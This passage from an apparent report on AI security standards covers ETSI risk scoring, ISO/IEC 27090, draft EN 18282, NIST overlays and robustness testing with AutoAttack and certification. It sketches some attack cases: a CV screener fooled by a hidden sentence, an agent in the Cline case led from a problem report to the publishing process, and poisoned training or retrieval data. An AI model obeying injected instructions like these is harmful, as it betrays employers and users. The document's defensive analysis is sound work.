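This method is useful for AI partly because it doesn't require incident records. An insurer can estimate the chance of car theft by counting stolen cars, but no such count exists for attacks on AI systems. In a TVRA, the analyst estimates likelihood from the effort an attack requires and the attacker's motivation, so they can assess an attack that has never happened outside a laboratory.

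The estimate is hard to check because "possible" doesn't mean 10% a year or any other percentage, and ETSI accepts that the effect of motivation can't be calculated as a probability. Better records would help. *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) lists a common format for reporting AI incidents, with a scoring system, among the projects of ETSI's committee on AI security. Scott Cadzow chairs that committee and co-wrote the ENISA report with two others, so ENISA's recommendation of an ETSI method isn't entirely independent.

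Attacks that transfer between models are harder to score. An attacker can design stickers on a public model without touching the car, which reduces the access needed. The same stickers may then work on several cars, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the work. ETSI lets analysts add 1 or 2 points to the impact for repeated attacks, but caps the total at 3. A fatal accident already has an impact of 3, so putting stickers on a thousand signs gets the same score as putting them on one.

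The points also describe the effort behind a successful attack, but no factor covers how often the attack succeeds. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, most stickers had no effect on commercial cars. An analyst could score the stickers as low effort because they are easy to make, or as high effort because most attempts fail. The standard doesn't specify which is right. This hardly matters for the model server, since an exploit for a known software flaw usually either works on a given version or doesn't.

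The effort an attack requires also falls over time, as the sticker example shows. ETSI warns that a system that resists attackers with High attack potential at launch may later resist only those with Basic potential, because people refine attacks and share them. It therefore tells analysts to consider what would happen if a vulnerability became public and to review their conclusions whenever the system or its surroundings change, though this guidance doesn't predict when someone will publish a tool.

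For slower changes, ETSI has a rule that comes from preparations for quantum computers, which may one day break common forms of encryption. Let X be the time an asset must stay secure, Y the time needed to replace its protection, T the time needed to develop trust in the replacement, and Z the time until attackers can break the present protection. If

X + Y + T > Z

the analyst must class the risk as critical, whatever the points say. Suppose a car will be on the road for 12 years, a new sign-recognition model takes a year to build and another year to gain people's trust, and a reliable sticker attack will take five years to develop. Then 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is more than 5, so the risk is critical from the start.

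This is a good reason to make the model in a car replaceable. But people keep finding new attacks on learned models, so Z is probably short for most models. The rule would then classify nearly every long-lived AI product as critical, so it couldn't help a manufacturer decide which product to deal with first.

Analysts may also disagree about the points. A second analyst might say that the sticker software is free to download and runs on a laptop, and give 0 for equipment instead of 7. That lowers the total to 11, so the attack needs only Enhanced-Basic potential. A third might agree and add that a competent programmer could do the work, which lowers expertise from 6 to 3 and the total to 8, or Basic. For the vandal and the self-braking car, the first two analysts get a risk of 3 and the third gets 6. On the scale for EU certification, the three totals correspond to "high", "substantial" and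 "basic".

None of the analysts has made an obvious mistake, and CVSS scores for ordinary software differ in the same way. But people who score attacks on models have fewer familiar attacks to compare a new one with than evaluators of ordinary products do. ETSI provides a spreadsheet that accepts only permitted values, which prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't help analysts choose the right value. It would help if analysts recorded their reasons for each value, because readers could then see that the disagreement above is mostly about whether free software counts as bespoke equipment.

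### The catalogues that feed the analysis

Analysts can only score attacks they have thought of, so they often start from a catalogue of attacks. According to Cadzow, there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI" when ETSI's group on the subject began work in 2019. The main catalogues still differ on what counts as one.

| Catalogue | What it counts | Detail about fields of use |
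|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Techniques that real attackers have used against computer systems | Separate lists for mobile devices and industrial control systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques against AI systems, including some that only researchers have tried | Mostly in its case studies |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Attacks on machine learning, classified by the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge | Mostly in examples |
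| OWASP's list for language-model applications | Risks, including design faults such as giving an agent too many permissions | Little, since it covers one type of system in any field |

An analyst who used only one of ATT&CK, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's list would miss something. ATT&CK catalogues break-ins to computer networks, so it includes stolen passwords, which NIST's taxonomy omits, but not doctored road signs, which NIST's taxonomy covers. OWASP's list is useful for finding faults before anyone exploits them, but an analyst can't score an entry on excessive permissions without first working out what an attacker would do with them.

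Combining catalogues produces a long list but adds little knowledge of any field of use. The student thesis *A comprehensive study about the current challenges in securing AI systems* (Jilch, 2021) collects 157 risks and threats from ENISA, ISO/IEC, Microsoft, MITRE, NIST and others. Nine of the list's ten groups are parts of an AI system or stages in its life, such as raw data, the learning algorithm and the output, and the tenth covers system-wide concerns. No group covers a field of use. The list also predates the widespread use of chatbots, so an analyst today would need a newer one.

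This arrangement makes sense for a catalogue meant for everyone. The catalogue helps an analyst remember to ask who can alter the raw data, but the analyst has to find out that, in this hospital, a contractor with access to the archive can do so.

### One method in two fields

ENISA has published two studies on AI security, one on medical imaging and one on forecasting electricity demand. The two fields make a good test of a shared method because systems in both learn from past records and make predictions that people act on. The table below illustrates how ETSI's steps apply to the tumour detector and to a model that predicts the next day's electricity use.

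| Step | Tumour detector | Demand forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Scans, labels and the model | Past consumption, weather forecasts and the model |
| Who could alter the data | A contributing hospital or an intruder in the archive | Someone who controls meters or the weather data |
| Threat | Manipulation: false labels make the model miss tumours | Manipulation: false readings make the forecast too low |
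| Harm | A patient goes without treatment | The operator has too little power ready and must buy more at short notice |
| Possible countermeasure | A second reading by a radiologist | Comparison with a simple forecast, and a reserve of power |

In the standard's terms, the main threat to both systems is manipulation of data, which would be listed as poisoning in a general catalogue. Some countermeasures would also be the same, such as limiting who can write to the training data. Others depend on the domain. A hospital can have a radiologist check a diagnosis, while a grid operator can keep reserve power in case a forecast is wrong.

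Confidentiality needs differ too. ETSI gives health records as an example of data that may need protection for decades, so X in the rule above is large for the scans. Tomorrow's forecast may be worth stealing today, perhaps to trade on electricity prices, but has little value a day later. Readings from individual households are more sensitive, because they can show when people are at home. In the EU, data protection law may require a company to encrypt such records even if the analyst finds no viable attack on them.

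The analysis could easily leave out how long each attack would go undetected. The grid operator can compare the forecast with actual demand within a day, so an attacker who wants to cause lasting damage has to keep the errors small or make them look like bad luck. A missed tumour may not be discovered for months, and the model could give wrong answers about many other patients in the meantime. ETSI's impact scale has three levels of harm and no separate entry for delayed detection. An analyst who knows medicine would probably allow for the delay when choosing the level, but none of the ten steps specifically covers it.

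## Security standards written for AI systems in every sector

Once a risk analysis has identified which attacks to worry about, an organisation has to decide what to do about them. Three recent documents give guidance on this for every sector: a European standard from December 2025, an international one from October 2026, and a European draft to support the security rules of the EU's AI Act. They differ on where general security ends and AI-specific security begins, and all of them leave most domain-specific matters to the organisation that uses them.

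### ETSI's thirteen principles

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, sets minimum security requirements for AI systems, including those built on deep neural networks. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American security agencies. One of the standard's definitions still mentions "the voluntary Code".

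The 13 principles follow an AI system from design to disposal. Each contains numbered provisions for particular groups, mainly developers (who create or adapt a model), system operators (who run it) and data custodians (who control its data). "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For example, developers must test every system they release, but they are only advised to use independent testers.

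The principles combine general and AI-specific measures. The principle on infrastructure requires an organisation to control access to its models and data, publish a policy for people who report flaws and prepare an incident plan. Any software company could follow these rules, but the same principle also requires developers to keep private training data inside the environments where they develop and train models. Another principle requires a threat model and recommends that it cover attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference.

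The mixture is convenient for a small company, which can work through one 16-page document. But the general rules are brief, and a company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 probably has more detailed versions of most of them.

No provision is specific to medicine, transport or any other field. The operator chooses controls after analysing its own threats, and may consider the cost of the controls and how much risk it is willing to accept. One provision requires a new risk review whenever someone adds or changes a setting. This should cover a hospital that connects its letter summariser to its drug-ordering system.

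A few provisions require more than anyone can deliver. Developers and operators shall ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", although a later provision states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they apply. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, says in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems as a result of this work, but the evidence better supports the provision on remaining risk.

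### Two provisions in practice

Provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers whose customers query a model over the internet to apply controls against attacks through the query interface. ETSI gives the example of limiting how fast customers can use the model.

Suppose the developer of the linear stop-sign classifier allows each customer 1,000 queries a day. Copying the classifier takes 10,001 queries if it returns full scores and about 200,000 if it returns only "stop sign" or "something else". A thief with one account would therefore need about 10 days in the first case and 200 in the second. A thief with 20 accounts would need only 10 days in the second case, so the developer should also look for accounts that seem to be working together.

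The same limit would be useless for an Android malware detector. DroidBreaker, which makes small edits to malicious apps, got 85% of them past the most resistant detector within 40 queries. A limit of 10 queries a day would slow this attack, but it would be unacceptable to an app store that scans thousands of legitimate apps. The provision makes sense for both products, but the developer can't choose the number without knowing the likely attack and what legitimate customers need. An assessor can't tell from the standard whether the limit is low enough.

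Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers who use training data from public sources to record how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A further provision recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address of each page, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot learns that someone took over a health website on 3 March and filled it with false articles about vaccines. If the records show that the developer copied the site on 20 February, these articles are not in the training data. If the developer copied it on 10 March, they can find the false articles, remove them and consider retraining the model. A developer who recorded only that the text came from a public web crawl would have no quick way to tell whether the false articles were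 in the training data, but might still argue that this record met the requirement, since recording web addresses and dates is only recommended.

Someone with medical knowledge has to notice that the articles are false and report them to the developers whose models might contain them, because the records alone don't reveal the attack.

### Advice for each threat

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, its standard on security threats to AI, on 14 October 2026. The standard is meant for organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI. Work on it began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's independent guide, *ISO/IEC 27090*.

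The ISO/IEC standard is organized by attack, while ETSI's follows the stages of a system's life. It covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. About a page on each describes the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and reduce them. One annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect.

A separate clause deals with how protective measures interact with threats and with each other. This is useful because a measure against one attack can make another attack easier. For example, a developer may log every customer's queries to spot someone copying the model. If the customers are hospitals, the log becomes a new store of medical data that an intruder could steal.

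ISO/IEC 27090 covers general security less than ETSI's standard does, with a clause on applying information security and an annex on AI versions of conventional attacks. The annex may help developers who don't realise that an old rule about data manipulation also applies to poisoning.

ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance rather than requirements, so it isn't suitable as a basis for certification. ISO27001security criticises it for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. Leaving out insiders would matter to the hospitals with the shared archive, whose attacker may be an employee, though a page on poisoning should help regardless of who does the poisoning. ISO27001security also complains that the emphasis on detection may suggest that controls can't deal with an unnoticed attack. This is a fair point, because a sandbox that contains no passwords limits the damage from a prompt injection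 even if no one notices the injection.

### The law behind the European draft

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as choosing job applicants. Others are safety components of products, such as lifts, that already need an outside assessment under EU law. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

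Article 15(5) contains the security rules. High-risk systems have to be resilient when unauthorised people try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". For AI-specific vulnerabilities, they must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of attack or weakness:

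- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The words "relevant circumstances" let one article apply to both a recruitment tool and a lift. They also mean that a provider can't tell from the article how much protection is enough. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards to fill in such details, and it amended the request in 2025, after the Act had become law. The resulting security standard is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, or draft EN 18282.

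The duties for systems such as recruitment tools were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. It has postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies more time to finish the standards and providers more time to adapt.

Many AI systems will also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of hardware and software products, which takes full effect in December 2027. Under Article 12 of that law, a high-risk AI system that is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the security rules in Article 15 of the AI Act. To qualify, the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity must show that the product achieves the level of protection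 required by Article 15.

Because of the last condition, ordinary software security isn't enough. A program that screens CVs might have signed updates and strong passwords but still approve any candidate who hides the right sentence in a CV. Its provider could hardly declare that the program had the protection Article 15 requires.

Some providers can't rely on Article 12, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own security rules, and generally excludes services that people use only through a website. The same CV-screening model could therefore be subject to both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act when an employer installs it, but only to the AI Act when the employer uses it online.

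### From circumstances to measures

Under draft EN 18282, a provider first determines the relevant circumstances by describing the system's scope and operational context, listing the assets that matter for security, and examining how people will operate and deploy the system. A mandatory annex covers AI-specific assets. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and selects measures.

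The draft distinguishes a system's environment, which consists of long-term physical, digital and organisational factors, from its circumstances, which are "situational, short-term" conditions that create or shape a risk. For the CV-screening program, one environmental factor might be that it reads files written by strangers and can invite candidates to interviews. A circumstance might be that 4,000 people have applied for one job and only two recruiters are at work, so nobody is checking the program's choices.

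The distinction helps identify temporary dangers that a description of the system's normal use would miss. It is also hard for providers to apply, because they sell the program before knowing how busy each employer will be. The provider can plan for likely conditions and warn customers about others, but the employer can more easily see that the two recruiters can't keep up.

This procedure resembles ETSI's method for threat, vulnerability and risk analysis. A provider is supposed to feed the results into the risk management that the AI Act requires for the whole system, and the draft doesn't set up a separate system for managing risk. The European standard for the required risk management, prEN 18228, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The security standard may therefore be ready before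 the risk management standard.

The clause on measures follows the wording of Article 15(5). It gives five types of measures for each of the five kinds of attack or weakness. The examples below apply the five types to the hospital that sends false labels to a shared archive of scans.

| Type of measure | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep the attack from succeeding | A second radiologist confirms each label |
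| Detect | Notice an attack or an attempt | Software compares each hospital's labels with those for similar scans |
| Respond | Act once someone notices it | The group stops accepting the hospital's scans and sends all cases to radiologists |
| Resolve | Remove the cause | The group deletes the false labels and retrains the model |
| Control | Limit the consequences over time | The group caps the number of scans that any one hospital can supply |

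The types overlap, since the cap also makes some attacks less likely to succeed. But a group can use the list to find steps it has missed. For example, it may have paid for a second radiologist but not decided what doctors should use while the model is out of service.

Choosing a sensible measure still requires knowledge of the attack. The group might prefer to cap each hospital's share of the archive at, say, 10%, so that every hospital could contribute more scans as the archive grew. Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor in a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. If models that read scans behave the same way, a 10% cap would offer less protection as the archive grew.

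The draft spends about eleven pages on measures for the five kinds of attack or weakness, but only about one page, under a separate heading, on threats to generative models, including language models. CEN-CENELEC defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and some of the other measures will help against them. Even so, the provider of the CV-screening program will probably find more advice on poisoned data than on the hidden sentence that is the program's most obvious danger. This imbalance comes from Article 15(5) of the law, which doesn't name prompt injection.

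### Permission to use something else

The introduction to the draft contains four principles for applying it. Under the third, a provider may use alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", but must be able to justify them in the technical documentation. The stated reason is that security techniques for AI are still evolving and aren't equally mature for every type of system.

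CaMeL blocks nearly all prompt injections but reduces the number of tasks that an agent completes. Instead of using a design like this, the provider of the CV-screening program could remove the program's ability to send invitations and require a recruiter to read every CV that the program approves. A candidate could still fool the model, but the recruiter would probably notice that the person wasn't qualified. A standard that required one technical design would rule out this reasonable alternative.

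A less careful provider could use the same principle to avoid an expensive measure. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what counts as reasonably attainable and on who reads the justification. For most of the purposes listed in the AI Act, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. Authorities can ask for the technical documentation, but they might not do so until something has gone wrong. Buyers receive the instructions for use, which must state the level of security that the provider has tested, but they don't automatically receive the justification for leaving a measure out.

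This principle improves the draft. If the draft contained only fixed measures, some would already be unsuitable for certain systems, and others would become outdated before the committee could revise them. However, the principle also allows two providers to follow the draft and end up with very different protection.

### A draft behind schedule

The draft was due to go to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, in August 2025, but this began more than eight months late, on 7 May 2026. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to the German edition of the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the national standards body DIN. No result of the enquiry appears to be public. In November 2026, DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed only the May draft.

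Draft EN 18282 is planned for publication on 12 January 2027, which looks possible but tight. The best comparison is EN 18286, a standard on quality management. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that it was approved in June 2026, between seven and eight months later. At the same pace, draft EN 18282 would be approved in December or early January. After publication, providers of recruitment tools would have less than eleven months to apply the standard before their duties begin, and it gives no presumption of conformity until the EU cites it in the Official Journal.

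In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up some delayed AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If this applies to draft EN 18282, a mistake reported during the enquiry could remain in the first edition, and providers would have to build their systems around it.

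The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC describe it as exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The open enquiry is a safeguard, but a weaker one if nobody has to act on the comments before publication.

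On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog, called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### When two standards divide one system

Draft EN 18282 excludes conventional cybersecurity, so it leaves the servers, accounts and software libraries around a model to other standards. This avoids repeating existing rules, but Article 15(5) of the Act requires the whole AI system to be resilient. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also mentions attacks on the underlying infrastructure.

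Following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the requirements the standard covers. A provider could therefore follow every clause of draft EN 18282 and still have to show separately that a malicious package, like the infected versions of LiteLLM, couldn't steal its passwords.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act should eventually cover much of this ground. The first appeared on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as generic principles and says more than 30 standards are in preparation in total. Some will add detailed requirements for specific product categories. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* reports that ETSI released 17 final drafts in August 2026, covering network devices, security products and household devices,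 among others. The EU has thus chosen a horizontal standard supplemented by more specific ones for ordinary products too. A company that sells an AI system may still have to rely on the generic principles unless its product also belongs to one of the categories.

The boundary between the two sets of standards is less clear than the scope of draft EN 18282 suggests. CEN-CENELEC defines model theft to include copying a model "through direct access". The draft therefore covers an attack in which an intruder uses a stolen password to download the parameters, although every step is conventional. It also defines the model deserialisation attack, in which loading a model file runs hidden code because of a weakness in the loading software.

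Covering these attacks twice does little harm beyond extra paperwork for the provider if both standards lead to the same measure, such as encrypting the file or using a safer format. Differing definitions can cause more confusion. In ETSI's standard, data poisoning means putting malicious data into a training set. In draft EN 18282, it also includes tampering with data that a model retrieves while in use. If someone slips a false document into the files that a hospital's chatbot searches, that counts as data poisoning under the draft but not under ETSI's standard. Two suppliers could both report testing for data poisoning and mean different things.

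A gap between standards is more dangerous than an overlap. In the Cline case, the attack began with a problem report that an AI agent read and ended in the process for publishing the software. A team responsible for AI security might have judged the first step acceptable because the agent only sorted reports. A team responsible for conventional security might have protected the publishing process without realising that a stranger could give commands to a program that shared files with it. Each team could have followed its own standard and still missed the attack if its work stopped at the boundary between them. Somebody has to trace the attack from the first message to the final harm.

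There can also be gaps between AI standards and sector rules. For example, an attacker might hack electricity meters and alter their readings. The weakness in the meters is a product security problem, and if the false readings end up in a demand forecaster's training data, the attack is also data poisoning. But the control centre also has an older check on whether the readings agree with each other. An AI standard doesn't cover this check because it isn't a learned model, and only someone who knows the grid will remember that false readings can pass it if they are consistent.

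Companies have to deal with these combinations. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about the planned AI Act standards and those for their own sectors. They focused particularly on start-ups and small firms, which are less likely to have separate specialists for each standard.

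### Layers and overlays

ENISA's *Multilayer Framework*, by Polemi and Praça, arranges the same material into general, AI-specific and sector layers. An organisation uses all three. The operator of an electricity demand forecaster would secure its servers under the first layer, check its training data under the second, and use knowledge of the grid under the third to decide how much reserve power to keep in case the forecast is wrong.

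The framework applies all three layers to the same system, so its users can see the boundaries between them, which is an advantage over two separate standards. Its weakness is the third layer, which is only as good as the advice available for each sector. A company in a sector without such advice has to develop that layer itself.

ENISA published the framework in 2023 as a set of recommendations, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with EU law. It has still had some influence, as ETSI refers readers to it under four of the 13 principles: those on design, threats, testing and monitoring.

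In the United States, NIST is using overlays to build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular situation by selecting controls, changing some of them, filling in blanks and adding explanations. For example, one control requires an organisation to limit failed login attempts but leaves the number blank, and an overlay can supply it.

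In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five cases:

- using generative AI, such as a chatbot or an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI

NIST published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026. The existing control on least privilege limits users, and the programs that act for them, to the access they need for their tasks. An overlay for agents could, for example, specify that every tool connected to an agent counts as access. An organisation would then have to justify giving a mail assistant access to both strangers' messages and its owner's private files.

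These cases are defined by type of use, not by sector, which suits agents because a mail assistant has much the same weaknesses in a bank as in a hospital. The approach also lets a security team keep its existing catalogue and audits, with general and AI-specific controls in one list. A hospital still has to work out for itself what happens if an agent orders the wrong drug.

NIST's other project, the Cyber AI Profile, is higher-level and builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as knowing what equipment it has and being able to recover from an attack. The preliminary draft of December 2025 explains how AI affects these outcomes and suggests which to prioritise. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI, so only part of it concerns attacks on AI.

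A manager could use the profile to decide that recovering a poisoned model is a priority, and an engineer could then use an overlay to choose the controls. Neither the profile nor the overlays contain a measurement that would let a buyer compare two products.

### Flexibility and comparability

Horizontal standards have practical advantages. A company that sells one language model to banks, hospitals and carmakers can't maintain a separate security programme for each customer. If all of them ask for the same records of training data, the company can prepare them once. A common standard also helps customers with no AI specialists to ask sensible questions, and it is already available when someone invents a use that no sector committee has considered. Cadzow makes a similar argument for EN 304 223 in Help Net Security, defending it as a common foundation for AI in critical services and infrastructure.

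The drawback is that conformity reveals little about how well a product resists attack. Suppose two companies sell CV-screening programs, and both follow draft EN 18282. The first assumes that a candidate can submit one CV and never sees the result. The second assumes that an attacker buys the program and practises on it for a month. Each tests its own program and reports that 2% of attacks succeeded. The second program has passed a much harder test, but a buyer who compares only the percentages would think the two programs equally safe.

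CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. This is hard to reconcile with letting each provider determine the relevant circumstances and justify its own alternative measures. The criteria may ensure that every provider answers the same questions, and the documentation should show an expert why the answers differ. That would be much better than a bare claim that a product is secure, but it would not rank products.

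The standard for testing face recognition against photos and masks is flexible but still gives comparable results. It sets no pass mark, so a bank can be stricter than an office buying a cheap door lock, but laboratories all calculate the same error rates and report them separately for each kind of fake. An AI standard for every sector could similarly require providers to report the attacker's assumed knowledge, access and number of attempts with each result. A buyer comparing the two CV programs could then see that they had been tested differently.

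None of these documents has been in use long enough to show whether organisations that follow them suffer fewer successful attacks. The strongest argument for them so far is that they make organisations consider attacks they would otherwise have missed, while letting people who know the application choose the protections.

| Document | General security | AI-specific security | Domain-specific matters | Status |
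|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Included briefly | Included under the same principles | Left to each organisation's risk analysis | Adopted in December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | A clause on information security and an annex on AI versions of conventional attacks | About a page on each threat | Left to each organisation | Published in October 2026 |
| Draft EN 18282, CEN-CENELEC | Left to other standards, with some overlap | Five types of measure for each kind of attack or weakness | Provider determines the relevant circumstances | Sent to enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
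| ENISA's three layers | First layer | Second layer | Third layer, for some sectors | Recommendations from 2023 |
| NIST's overlays | Existing catalogue of controls | Controls adapted to types of use | Left to each organisation | Proposed in August 2025, with a first outline in January 2026 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Existing list of outcomes | Priorities and explanations for AI | Left to each organisation | Preliminary draft in December 2025 |

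## Testing a defence and deciding whether it passes

When two companies each report that 2% of attacks on their CV-screening programs succeeded, a buyer can compare the programs only if both companies ran the same test. A standard for such a test has to specify what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has, which changes the attacker may make, how the tester searches for a successful attack, what the tester counts, and what result is good enough to pass. Each choice depends on an assumption about where people will use the system.

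| What the test must fix | A choice that suits picture classifiers | Why it may not suit another system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and budget | The attacker knows the whole model and can make thousands of attempts | A job applicant may submit one CV and never see its score |
| Permitted changes | Every pixel may change slightly | A malicious app must still run |
| Attack procedure | Software follows the model's gradient | A criminal has to make and try on each mask |
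| Metric | Share of pictures still classified correctly | A malware detector's false alarms matter too |
| Pass mark | None, because researchers only rank the models | A hospital has to decide whether to use a tumour detector |

### Measuring robust accuracy

Researchers agree most about how to test picture classifiers. Their usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Suppose a test has n pictures, the correct label for picture xᵢ is yᵢ, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most e. If f is the model and d is a list of changes, the true robust accuracy is

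(number of pictures for which f(xᵢ + d) = yᵢ for every permitted d) / n

A tester cannot try every permitted d, because even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. The tester instead searches for a d that causes an error. A poor search misses some of these, so the measured robust accuracy can be much higher than the true figure but never lower.

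This made it easy for researchers to overestimate their own defences when testing them. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the problem by running four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two follow the gradient, using different measures of the model's error. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it works even when the gradient is useless.

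A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Suppose a model gets 940 of 1,000 unaltered pictures right. One attack fools it on 200 of these and another on 180, and both succeed on 150 of the same pictures. The model's robust accuracy is 74% against the first attack alone and 76% against the second. Together the two attacks fool it on 230 pictures, so its combined robust accuracy is 71%.

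Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench is a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and lorries. The attacker may change each brightness value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, almost the same as in the stop-sign example. An undefended model in the ranking gets about 95% of unaltered pictures right and 0% under attack. Amini and colleagues raised the record accuracy under attack to 75.28% in *MeanSparse* (2024). Their model gets about 94% right without an attack, so it makes about four times as many mistakes under attack.

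A score of 100% may be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues, who held the previous record, predicted in 2024 that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with larger models and more data. They showed people pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the original object. In those cases, a model loses marks for an answer that a person might also give.

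RobustBench also generally excludes models that make random choices or solve an optimisation problem while classifying a picture, because AutoAttack is less reliable on them. The best-established test in the field therefore covers one kind of input, one kind of change and most kinds of model. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model in the ranking, RobustBench can record the lower result.

### What a pixel bound leaves out

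Researchers adopted the limit of 8/255 because changes of that size are hard to see and a shared limit lets them compare results. It doesn't represent any particular attacker. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, researchers usually halve the limit to 4/255.

A black sticker over the white lettering on a stop sign might change the brightness of each pixel it covers by 0.8, about 25 times the CIFAR-10 limit, but cover only 5% of the picture. A model could resist every change within the limit and still misread the sign, or resist stickers and still fail when every pixel changes slightly, so passing one test doesn't predict passing the other.

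The limit makes even less sense for a malware detector that describes an app as a list of ones and zeros. A limit below 1 per entry allows no changes, while a limit of 1 lets the attacker change every entry at once, including those that make the app work. The tester has to start from the edits an attacker can make without breaking the app.

### Proof instead of attack

For some models, a tester can replace the search with a proof. The absolute weights in the linear stop-sign classifier add up to 200, so changing each pixel by at most e can shift its score by at most 200e. If e is 0.03, a picture that scores 8 will still score at least 2 after any permitted attack. The classifier's answer for that picture has certified robustness, which means there is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter it. A picture that scores 4 has no such proof, and the attack described earlier fools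 the classifier on it.

The proof doesn't show that the answer is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which they have a proof. An attack gives a figure that may be too high, while a proof gives one that may be too low:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

If the lower and upper bounds are 60% and 70%, the true figure lies between them. A wide gap may mean that the attacks are weak, the proof method is crude, or both.

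Deep networks are much harder to certify than linear models. One method starts with the range of values each pixel could have and calculates the range each layer of the network could produce. The ranges tend to grow too wide because the method doesn't track how values are related. For example, if a is between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two as separate numbers gives a range from −1 to 1. After many layers, the method may fail to certify a picture even when no attack on it could succeed. More exact methods can take too long on large networks.

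Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) studied another method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each one and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive that answer, where p is more than half. The answer can't change as long as the total change to the original picture is smaller than

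R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.98, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.05 and R is about 0.51. Since the tester can only estimate p from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at one in a thousand.

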